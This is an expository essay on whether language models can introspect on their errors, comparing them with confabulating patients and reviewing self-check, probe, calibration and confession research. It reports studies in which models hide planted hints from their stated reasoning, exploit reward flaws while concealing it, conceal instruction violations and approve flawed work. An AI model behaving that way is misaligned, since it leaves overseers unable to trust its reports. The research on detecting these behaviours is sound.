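Researchers can test many more cases if they plant the cause of an error themselves. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put worked examples before each multiple-choice question, and the right answer in every example was (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to justify it. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

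Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, or the answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

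The team also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a planted flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Unlike in a self-check, the researchers didn't ask the models why they had chosen an answer. A model that left the hint out of its reasoning might have mentioned it if asked directly. The hints also gave the answer away, so the models needed no reasoning to use them. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well disclose more. But a user who read the reasoning to find the cause of an error would still have been misled, because the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

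A higher rate of disclosure wouldn't prove that a model knew what had influenced it. The hint is in the prompt, so a model could simply mention every hint it sees. It would then disclose 100% of the hints it had used, just as a checker that calls everything wrong catches every error. To rule this out, researchers would also need to count how often the model credits a hint that made no difference, as Maier's volunteers did. A disclosure is informative only if

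P(model credits the hint | the hint changed the answer) > P(model credits the hint | the hint was there but changed nothing)

### A fluent diagnosis

In Brianne Lee's study of the three exam answers, a model explained its errors at length. The exam had asked "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old's was about ice hockey tickets. In 603 sessions, Lee asked a model to match the answers to the writers, then told it the correct matches and asked what had led to its choices. A program counted the explanations that contained "stereotype" or a related word. The accuracy and confidence figures in the table come from the sessions with no extra information or advice in the prompt.

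| Model | Matches that were right | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more often than any other model, and 108 of its 114 explanations began by thanking the user. In the explanations Lee read, it criticised its own reasoning, for example for treating enthusiasm about sport as a sign of youth. But it was also the least accurate and most confident model. It attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult 90% of the time.

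GPT-4o was wrong almost as often as DeepSeek but used the word "stereotyping" in only two explanations. How often a model used the word seems to have depended more on the model's style than on its errors.

DeepSeek's diagnosis may well have been true. It usually took the formal answer for an adult's, so its errors did follow a stereotype. But once Lee had revealed the ages, anyone reading the transcript could have reached the same diagnosis. Lee concludes that such explanations are better treated as plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement. That fits the results, but the study didn't test it directly, because it didn't establish what had caused any particular match.

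DeepSeek's poor results also count less against its insight than they seem to. It gave each explanation after the matching was over and began the next session with no memory of it, so the diagnosis could not have improved the results. Lee suggests giving the model another attempt in the same session. Counting how often the model used a word also doesn't show whether it was applying the word to itself, and all three texts were on one topic.

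Another of Lee's results could support a better test. When the prompt labeled the answers as coming from "a community-college biology final", Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%, so the researcher knows one cause of its errors. If the model's explanations were informative, they should cite the label as a cause more often when it had produced a mistake than when it was present but did no harm. Lee's published word counts combine sessions with and without the label, so they can't be used for this test.

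### Reports that follow the cause

The best evidence that models can sometimes report what drives their decisions comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025) by Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, which applies the human study's approach to language models. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays. They randomly assigned a weight to each feature, so in choices between flats, for example, quiet surroundings might matter much more than natural light. The training examples showed which option to choose but never stated the weights. When asked how much each feature counted, the models gave answers that correlated, though imperfectly, with the weights they had learned.

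Because the weights were random, a model couldn't have guessed them from what people usually want in a flat. It also couldn't have inferred them from the conversation, which contained no earlier choices. Different weights led to different reports, whereas the split-brain patient's explanation didn't depend on the real cause of the behavior.

Further training on accurate reports made the models better at describing their weights. The improvement extended to decisions that the researchers hadn't trained them to make, so the models had probably learned more than a list of answers.

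The result still doesn't show that a model observes a decision as it makes it. The model might have learned both a habit of choosing quiet flats and a belief that quiet matters from the same training examples. Its report would then be accurate because the habit and the belief share a source, and it could become false if something changed only one of them. The model could also imagine a few choices and infer from them how much weight it gives each factor. And the study concerned stable preferences, whereas someone asking about a mistake usually wants to know what went wrong on one occasion.

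### A test that separates the two

The evidence supports a distinction between explanations that a model rebuilds from the visible text and reports that vary with the cause of the error. Knowing whether an explanation is true isn't enough to tell which kind it is, because DeepSeek could have rebuilt a true one from the text.

To test whether a model's explanation reflects the real cause of its error, researchers need to change the cause while keeping the visible text the same. For example, two versions of a model might both answer 85 to 36 + 59. In one, researchers have disrupted the path that makes the rough estimate. In the other, they have trained the model to carry digits internally and then disrupted the carrying. If both versions output "I forgot to carry the 1", the explanation carries no information about the cause, although it happens to be true of the second version. If the explanations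 differ in a way that matches the two faults, some information about the cause must be reaching them. Concept injection applies the same logic to a planted thought instead of a mistake.

It would also help to have another model explain the error from the transcript, much as Morris and colleagues used observers, and to count how often a model attributes its error to a suspected cause that was present but had no effect.

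An ordinary user can't run such a test, but sometimes doesn't need one. If the model wrote "6 + 9 = 14" in its working and carried that number through to a wrong total, both the model and the user can find the faulty step by rereading, although rereading won't show why the network wrote 14.

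## Where does the comparison between patients and models break down?

Comparing models with patients is useful only if it helps predict what models will do. Similar wording is weak evidence for the comparison, because models learned to write from people and tend to sound like them whatever is happening inside the network. Some of the comparison's predictions have held up, but others would mislead a user.

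### What it predicts correctly

A patient whose stroke has cut off all information about an arm can still give a fluent, sincere and wrong answer about it. If models are similar, a model checking its own work without the necessary information should still produce a confident report that there are no errors, and making the model more capable shouldn't help much.

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, the psychiatrist Fukui (2026) planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. In one contract, one section capped a party's liability and another removed the cap. When a single copy of a model reviewed the whole document, nine of the ten models missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions. When five copies reviewed different sections and their findings were combined into one report, the same nine models missed between 74% and 100%. Extended reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.7 only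 a little. Fukui later found that the section assignments hadn't matched the documents, but in a smaller rerun with correct assignments, detection still fell from 87.5% to 15%. The models were checking someone else's documents, but self-checks have the same limit, because a copy that has read only one of two conflicting passages can't notice the conflict.

The comparison also predicts that a patient or model can have information about a fault without reporting it. Some patients deny their paralysis but stay in bed, and in Izawa and colleagues' quantized models, the activations revealed the quantization but the answers did not.

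A third prediction is that a change of viewpoint can help, as video helps some patients. This held for planted errors, which models named more often when the error also appeared under someone else's label. It failed for quantization, but that was a poor test because the quantized models' text showed so little sign of the damage. A fairer test would use damage that is obvious in the writing. Users can therefore expect rereading to help only with errors that leave some trace in the text.

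### No earlier healthy state

Izawa and colleagues point out that patients with anosognosia once had working monitoring circuits, whereas models "likely never developed them". Many patients regain awareness within months, but a model's weights don't change without further training. If a model never had the ability to monitor itself, developers have to build that ability rather than restore it.

Models may be able to learn to report their own preferences accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, describes models that learned hidden preferences by practising decisions. With enough practice, they also began to report those preferences accurately, although nobody had trained them to report anything. During training, the preferences moved to earlier layers of the network. The researchers hypothesize that a model can report a preference only if it is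 represented where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use it. The small models that computed a correct sum too late to use it in checking had a similar problem.

For a model, the closest thing to a patient's healthy state before injury is the model before its assistant training. That training made models more overconfident in the percentages they gave, but it also seems to have given Gemma its ability to detect injected thoughts. So assistant training can't be treated simply as an injury.

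### Patients resist and models give in

Anosognosia can be specific to one deficit. Izawa and colleagues cite evidence that patients can be unaware of a paralysis but aware of a loss of vision or sensation, or the reverse, which suggests that the brain has separate monitors. A doctor may therefore be able to trust a patient's account of back pain while discounting the same patient's account of an arm. Models' self-checks are also uneven. Gemma's were much better on trivia than on judging how two sentences relate. But nobody has mapped this unevenness well enough for a user to know which of a model's verdicts to trust.

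Patients also hold on to their beliefs when others argue with them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad contrasts them with models in a published conversation with Claude, *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025). Some patients become violent when confronted with the evidence, while Claude, according to Harnad, is "overtrained to admit at once". For example, Claude had explained that patients defend false beliefs because contradiction threatens their sense of reality. Harnad objected that nobody knows the mechanism and called the explanation empty, and Claude immediately agreed that it had been filling a gap. Harnad may well be right, but Claude's agreement is hardly evidence that he is.

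A doctor examining a patient with a known paralysis mainly has to watch for false denials, but a user questioning a model also has to watch for false admissions of error. The clinical scale that grades patients by how much prompting they need to acknowledge their deficit wouldn't work on a model, because a model that gave in to every objection would score as fairly aware even if it had made no mistake. Models vary in how readily they give in, and some recent ones are hard to sway.

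### Motives and rewards

Denial may protect a patient from distress, although the evidence for this is mixed. If it does, a doctor has a reason to be gentle and to choose the moment carefully. A model's judgment of its own answer depends on what its training rewarded, such as correct answers or replies that people liked. A gentler question might make the model more or less likely to admit an error, but there is no reason to expect that it would reveal knowledge the model was withholding to protect itself. Changing the rewards is more promising. Harnad adds that patients feel the conflict and Claude feels nothing, but the argument about rewards doesn't depend on whether that is true.

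Fukui thinks some failures resemble a different condition, anosodiaphoria, in which patients acknowledge a deficit but are indifferent to it. In one of the contract reviews, Fukui privately questioned the copies of Claude Opus 4.7 while they worked. One said the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath". Yet the final report flagged none of the four contradictions and approved the work. If Fukui is right, better detection wouldn't have helped, because the failure came after detection.

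The example doesn't quite establish this, because noticing that a contract favors one side is different from noticing that two of its clauses can't both hold. The model may never have found the contradictions it failed to report. Fukui also couldn't measure how often this happens, because the automated judge used to detect false reassurance was right in at most about half of the cases it flagged. Fukui uses the term to describe behavior and doesn't claim that a model has the patient's brain damage or emotions.

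### Hallucination, confabulation or neither

Several clinicians want to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "hallucination", unlike "confabulation", suggests that a model is conscious. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also says that "hallucination" puts the error in the wrong place, and distinguishes ordinary from delusional confabulation. In a letter that AuntMinnie reports in *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?*, a physician named Thornton says that "hallucination" stigmatises people who experience hallucinations.

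The psychiatric researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) give the most careful version of this position in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*. They say that patients and models behave similarly, since both fill gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. They reserve the term "hallucination" for speech-recognition software that transcribes words nobody spoke, because it at least has a sound signal to misread.

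The term "confabulation" also assumes that nothing inside the model indicates that the answer is false, but Gemma's network often carried some information that an answer was wrong. Smith and colleagues compare models to an unchecked left hemisphere, with human reviewers doing the checking that the right hemisphere would do. The theory of the hemispheres behind this comparison has mixed experimental support.

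Researchers who build detection tools have given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a confabulation is a wrong and arbitrary answer, one that may change when the model is asked the same question again. For example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for an answer that stays wrong however the model is run. A common misconception that a model repeats every time would count as a confabulation under the second definition but not the first. Clinical and technical uses also conflict. De Boer and colleagues give as an example of confabulation the answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*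 calls this a semantic illusion, because the person or model has the knowledge needed to avoid the error.

The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, and that none of these mental metaphors helps anyone understand chatbots' factual mistakes. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* proposes the term "bullshit", arguing that ChatGPT aims to produce convincing text, not to say things about the world, even when what it says is true.

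If "bullshit" meant complete indifference to truth, a model's judgments of its own answers should be no better than chance, but Gemma's were clearly better. A defender of the term could reply that this accuracy is a by-product of imitating text that is mostly true. That may be so, but the accuracy can still be informative. Pantsar and Fabry's objection is harder to answer. The best reason to keep "confabulation" is that it marks a testable difference between falsehoods that the network registers and those it doesn't, but plain words could describe that difference with less risk of suggesting a mind.

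### Whether there is a self to report on

Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* raises a more basic objection to the comparison. A patient who misjudges an arm still has that arm and is still a continuing person, whereas Zakharova argues that a model has no persistent subject. The paper compares a model's self-descriptions to a fictional character's diary, which can read like introspection although the character doesn't exist. It also argues that people who introspect can't be mistaken about whose state they are reporting, but a model can, because it relies on public text that would support the same judgement about another system.

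One of Lederman and Mahowald's results fits the objection that models' reports about themselves rest on public text. After an injection, Qwen often said "yes" about another model as readily as about itself. But other reports depended on states that the text couldn't reveal, so public text can't be the only basis for what models say about themselves. The objection also matters less for ordinary self-checks, because a model can judge whether a sum is wrong without knowing who did it.

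### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic published a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that included a psychiatrist's assessment. The psychiatrist talked to the model for about 20 hours using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts. The assessment described a relatively healthy but neurotic personality, with exaggerated worry and a compulsive need to comply.

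Fukui (2026), in *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?*, offers a clinician's observation, not a criticism. Psychiatrists interpret what patients say about themselves alongside their history, accounts from relatives and colleagues, and their behavior over time. The psychiatrist who interviewed the chatbot had none of this information, and so may have described only the kind of text a model writes when interviewed as a patient. Fukui also cites a finding by the research group Eleos AI, elsewhere in Anthropic's report, that the model stated largely consistent preferences among tasks. Among harmless tasks, however, these statements only weakly predicted its choices.

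The assessment also counted psychological defenses such as denial and rationalization. Another Claude model judged the replies and found defenses in 15% of replies from Claude Opus 4 and 2% of those from Mythos Preview. Fukui warns that if developers used such a score in training, a model could learn to avoid replies that score as defensive without changing in any deeper way.

One good reply is that Anthropic had said it was using psychodynamic concepts to interpret the conversations, not as evidence that the model's underlying processes were human. Another is that researchers can corroborate a model's reports in ways that no clinician can with a patient. They can put the same question to hundreds of fresh copies, compare the answers with what the copies do, or alter an internal state and see whether the report changes. The forum post *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their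 internal experience* cites evidence that some reports track internal states and behavior. This evidence weakens any suggestion that a model's self-reports can't be corroborated, but it supports Fukui's demand that someone corroborate them. The Eleos comparison was one such check, and the reports did poorly.

### Do people meet the standard?

Healthy people may not know themselves well enough to serve as the standard for patients and models. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, discusses theories that conscious experience is partly a story the brain constructs about itself without full access to its own workings. On this view, people's accounts of themselves are "partial, reconstructive, often confabulatory", and the split-brain patient's explanation of the shovel is a visible case of an ordinary process.

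Šekrst uses this to argue about consciousness. Safety researchers want a model's written reasoning to match its computation. But a model that could reliably read and report its own states would produce measurements rather than the kind of story that some theories associate with consciousness. Šekrst doesn't claim that models are conscious, and the argument depends on those theories, which others reject. The philosopher Galen Strawson, for example, denies that having a self requires a narrative.

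Šekrst's premise easily leads to the complaint that critics hold models to a standard people don't meet, though Šekrst doesn't make that complaint. It is partly fair, since nobody expects people to describe their own neurons.

The evidence doesn't show that people mostly invent their accounts of their own behavior. Nisbett and Wilson measured groups rather than individuals, an objection that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits to Smith and Miller (1978). Morris's participants described the weights behind their choices better than observers did. People can also evaluate their own thoughts, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out when it compares models with human confabulation.

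The complaint is also wrong about where the standard comes from. How accurate an explanation must be depends on its use, and a developer trying to fix a fault needs the real cause whether a person or a model gives the explanation. Šekrst accepts that safety should come first where the two aims conflict. People's accounts need corroboration too. In forensic psychiatry, Fukui's own field, clinicians learn early in their training not to base an assessment on a person's unsupported word, however articulate that person is.

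## Which checks work better than the question alone?

A model that judges its own answer unaided can use only what it already knows and what it can work out from the text. Its judgments are easy to check in programming, because a benchmark's tests show whether each program works. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open-weight models write programs and then judge them with a bare yes or no. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of working programs accepted and the share of failing ones rejected, ranged from 57% to 74%, where guessing gives 50%.

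The two models also leaned in opposite directions. On one benchmark, 40% of Qwen3-Coder's programs worked, but it accepted 72% of them. These figures imply that it accepted about 82% of its working programs and 65% of its failing ones (d′ 0.5). On another benchmark, 80% of gpt-oss's programs worked, but it accepted only 45%, or about half of the working ones and a quarter of the failing ones (d′ 0.7). Going by the verdicts alone, Qwen's programs looked better, although they were half as likely to work. (gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, and suppressing this cost it some accuracy.)

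### Evidence from outside the model

Running a program produces evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment of it. The agents in Luo and colleagues' study, which could run their code, substantially improved their work by checking and repairing it. Looking something up has the same advantage. A search of court records would have shown Schwartz that the Varghese decision didn't exist, whereas ChatGPT's reassurance came from the same model that had invented it.

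An outside check can catch only the errors it tests for. A calculator can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95, but not that those were the right numbers to add. If a model misreads a task and then writes its own tests, the tests may contain the same misreading, so the wrong program will pass. Tests that someone else wrote are safer. For many answers, though, there is no test or authoritative source, or the user has no time to consult one.

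### Asking again and comparing the answers

If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question, most of those answers must be wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar and others, turned this idea into a widely used method in 2024. The software samples about ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simpler version of the method, the score is

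semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. If six of ten answers name Sydney as Australia's capital and four name Canberra, the entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4), or 0.67 with natural logarithms. If all ten say Sydney, it is zero, exactly as if all ten had correctly said Canberra.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79. A self-check that showed the model some alternative answers and measured the probability it assigned to "True" scored 0.70. Semantic entropy sometimes failed to group answers correctly by meaning. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as disagreeing, because the year doesn't imply the day.

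The method has performed worse in later comparisons. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 ways of detecting false answers on four open-weight models. The table gives the range across the models for several kinds of question answering.

| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.62–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.59–0.66 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.67–0.76 |
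| Probability the model gives to its answer being false | 0.68–0.77 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.74–0.81 |

Here all four models' own judgements, read from their probabilities instead of their words, beat semantic entropy. This test used five samples, half the original number, which may explain part of the drop. But *BEACON* (2026) also found an AUROC of only 0.60 for semantic entropy on its benchmark. It reached 0.82 by combining semantic entropy with 30 other measurements, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased.

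Another explanation is that the errors have changed. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. As models grew larger, the varying errors became much rarer, but the repeated ones stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores are close to guaranteed, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and the researchers selected the repeated errors for their lack of it. A more informative result is that asking the model whether its answer was true did better than semantic entropy on the repeated errors in seven of eight comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75. Sampling and a self-check therefore miss somewhat different errors.

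A model can give consistent answers to most questions and still get many of them wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed coursework in which 53 graduate students asked a model each question in a set 50 times. On expert-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller test, that error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of the questions, so anyone who samples multiple-choice answers should shuffle the options each time.

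In long answers, one false claim can also lead to others. If a biography wrongly calls someone a chemist, the model may go on to invent a chemistry prize, and new samples that start from the same false premise will tend to agree. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. These follow-on claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, but the mechanism doesn't obviously depend on size.

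### Using a different model

A second model may contain information that the first lacks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compares several ways of using a second model, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate.

| Check | Academic multiple choice | Trivia with a passage to read | Trivia from memory | School mathematics |
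|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model if the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Measure how improbable the second model finds the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Have the second model answer too, and compare | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, first model only | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Asking the second model for a verdict was almost useless, though larger models would probably do better. Having it answer the question itself worked well throughout, partly because it was better at the questions than the models it checked. In mathematics, one checker solved 90% of the problems, while some of the models it checked solved 24% to 37%.

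A checker of the same size can work if it makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 7B scored OLMo-3 7B's multiple-choice answers by how improbable they were, the scores predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty did no better than chance (0.50). But on trivia answers from Mistral 7B, a model of almost equal accuracy, Qwen's scores did worse than chance (0.42), while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share.

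Estimates of how often models share errors depend heavily on how the errors are counted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Tan and colleagues looked at questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. The 87% figure excludes models that answered correctly, and a question with few options leaves wrong models few ways to differ. The 9.6% figure is closer to what a user of a checker needs to know, which is how often the checker will repeat the first model's errors. However, it covers only one pair of older models and counts only errors that both always repeat.

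Shared errors may also be getting more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, once the influence of extreme values was limited. Models from the same family weren't clearly more alike than the rest, so choosing a model from another developer helps less than one might expect.

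These findings explain why studies disagree about letting several models vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, on seven benchmarks, a consensus of different models chose better answers than a model that judged its own candidates. But on the questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. A panel can therefore judge answers better than the model that wrote them and still do worse than the best single model.

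### Reading the activations directly

The probe in the *OpenHalDet* comparison, like the one Kumaran and colleagues trained on Gemma, picked up information missing from the model's stated confidence. But a probe must be trained on answers already known to be right or wrong, and the comparison tested its probes on the same kind of question they were trained on. A developer needs a probe that also works on questions whose answers nobody has marked yet.

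The table compares probes trained on the task they were tested on with probes trained on a different task. The programming results are from Campos and colleagues, and the other two are from Kumaran and colleagues.

| What the probe predicts | Tested on | AUROC, trained on the same task | AUROC, trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict on its program is right | Practical programming | 0.64 | 0.48 |
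| | Programming puzzles | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Whether Qwen3-Coder's program works | Practical programming | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| | Programming puzzles | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Whether Gemma will call its answer correct | Trivia | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| | How two sentences relate | 0.87 | 0.59 |

A probe that predicts whether to trust the model's verdict became useless on a new kind of programming task. Probes that predict whether the program works did better, and *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also describes its results for this kind of transfer as promising. But Campos and colleagues found that such probes succeed largely by recognising problems that the model tends to fail. When they compared only programs written for the same problem, after a change of programming language, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64. A developer can use such a probe to identify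 problems that need proper testing, but it is a poor way to choose between two attempts at the same problem.

Results outside programming are just as uneven. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes transferred well between school mathematics and olympiad problems. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested probes across three sets of questions without retraining them. On average, probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than that guess.

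Two changes have made probes more robust. Campos and colleagues looked for the small part of Qwen3-Coder's activations that controls its verdict by copying that part from one input to another and checking whether the verdict changed to match. A probe that read only this part had an AUROC of 0.73 when the programming language changed, versus 0.67 for an ordinary probe. The advantage didn't carry over to gpt-oss. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer and combined a probe on its activations with a probe on the first model's. On errors that the first model always repeated, this raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93, apparently because the second model's activations contained information that the first's lacked.

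### Training a model to report its own uncertainty

Developers can also try to improve the self-report itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, give an answer and then state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They subtracted a penalty for misplaced confidence:

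reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Claiming complete certainty earns 1 point if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. Stating 0.7 earns an average of 0.49, the highest possible. In general, the best confidence for an answer with probability p of being right is p itself, and the average reward is then p². This increases with p, so the model also has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. If the reward counted only the penalty, the model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

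In one test, researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, but removed some of those paragraphs. The other test covered six sets of questions on different subjects.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration gap | AUROC | Calibration gap, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
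| Rewards that include confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The gain in AUROC matters more than the near-perfect calibration, because rescaling alone could have fixed the calibration. The model had learned to give lower confidence to answers that were more likely to be wrong, and most of this improvement carried over to new subjects. An AUROC of 0.69 still means that, when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one would get the higher confidence almost a third of the time. On new subjects the model remained overconfident, and it sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that contradicted each other. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, without the new reward, reduced its calibration gap only from 0.37 to 0.34.

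### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report faults that it might otherwise be rewarded for hiding. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, called a confession, on request. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault does not lower that reward.

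In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that the counts might not be exact. It still labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but its confession reported that the letter had broken the rule. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a flawed grader for both answers and confessions. In its answers, the model learned to exploit the flaw, while its confessions became more accurate.

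On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because that average includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, the share of violations it concealed depends on how often it broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. The 4.4% also excludes false confessions, which matter to users because current assistants already tend to admit to errors they haven't made.

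Almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. OpenAI presents this as reassuring, and it is if the worry is deliberate deception, but it is also the main limitation of using confessions to find errors. Honesty training removes a reason to hide known errors, but it doesn't give the model the information it needs to notice others. A model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital has no known error to confess, just as a patient who feels their paralysed arm move is not lying when they say it moved. The training also uses no answer key, so a scoring model with the same false belief will reward a confession that reports no error.

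### How to test a self-check before relying on it

Published figures vary so much between models and tasks that anyone who plans to depend on a self-check should measure it on their own material. This takes an answer key and some counting:

1. Collect answers that the model really gave to the kind of question it will face, and mark each one right or wrong. Don't rely on planted errors, which are usually easier to notice than the model's own.
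2. Ask for a verdict on every answer, right ones included. Record hits (wrong answers that it calls wrong) and false alarms (right answers that it calls wrong).
3. Calculate sensitivity and bias. In terms of these two rates, d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and the criterion is half the sum of the two z-values.
4. Compare the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of all answers that are right. If they are the same, the check has added nothing.
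5. Give another model the same questions and answers and ask it for the same verdicts.
6. Repeat the test with a neutral question, such as "Is this answer right or wrong?", and a leading one, such as "I think this is wrong. Are you sure?"

Suppose a company marks 200 of a model's answers and finds that 150 are right and 50 are wrong.

| Checker and wording (invented) | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 150) | d′ | Criterion | Accepted answers that are right |
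|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, neutral | 20 | 9 | 1.30 | −0.90 | 82% |
| Same model, leading | 35 | 33 | 1.30 | −0.12 | 89% |
| Another model, neutral | 30 | 9 | 1.81 | −0.65 | 88% |

With the neutral wording, the same model has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, so d′ is −0.25 − (−1.55), or 1.30. Accepting only the answers that pass would raise accuracy from 75% to 82%. The leading question catches 15 more errors but also rejects 24 more right answers, and d′ stays the same, so the change in wording has only moved the criterion. The leading question could still be worthwhile if an error costs the company far more than a second look at a right answer.

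The other model catches 10 more errors than the self-check with no more false alarms, so the company should use it instead. The company should also check which errors each one misses. If the self-check catches some of the 20 errors that the other model accepts, using both may be worth the extra false alarms. Otherwise, the company will need a better source of information to find those 20.

Fifty errors give a rough estimate at best. A hit rate of 20 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 54%. If a model is right 98% of the time, it would take about 2,500 marked answers to find even 50 errors. Because checks often don't carry over to new material, the company would also need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the task.
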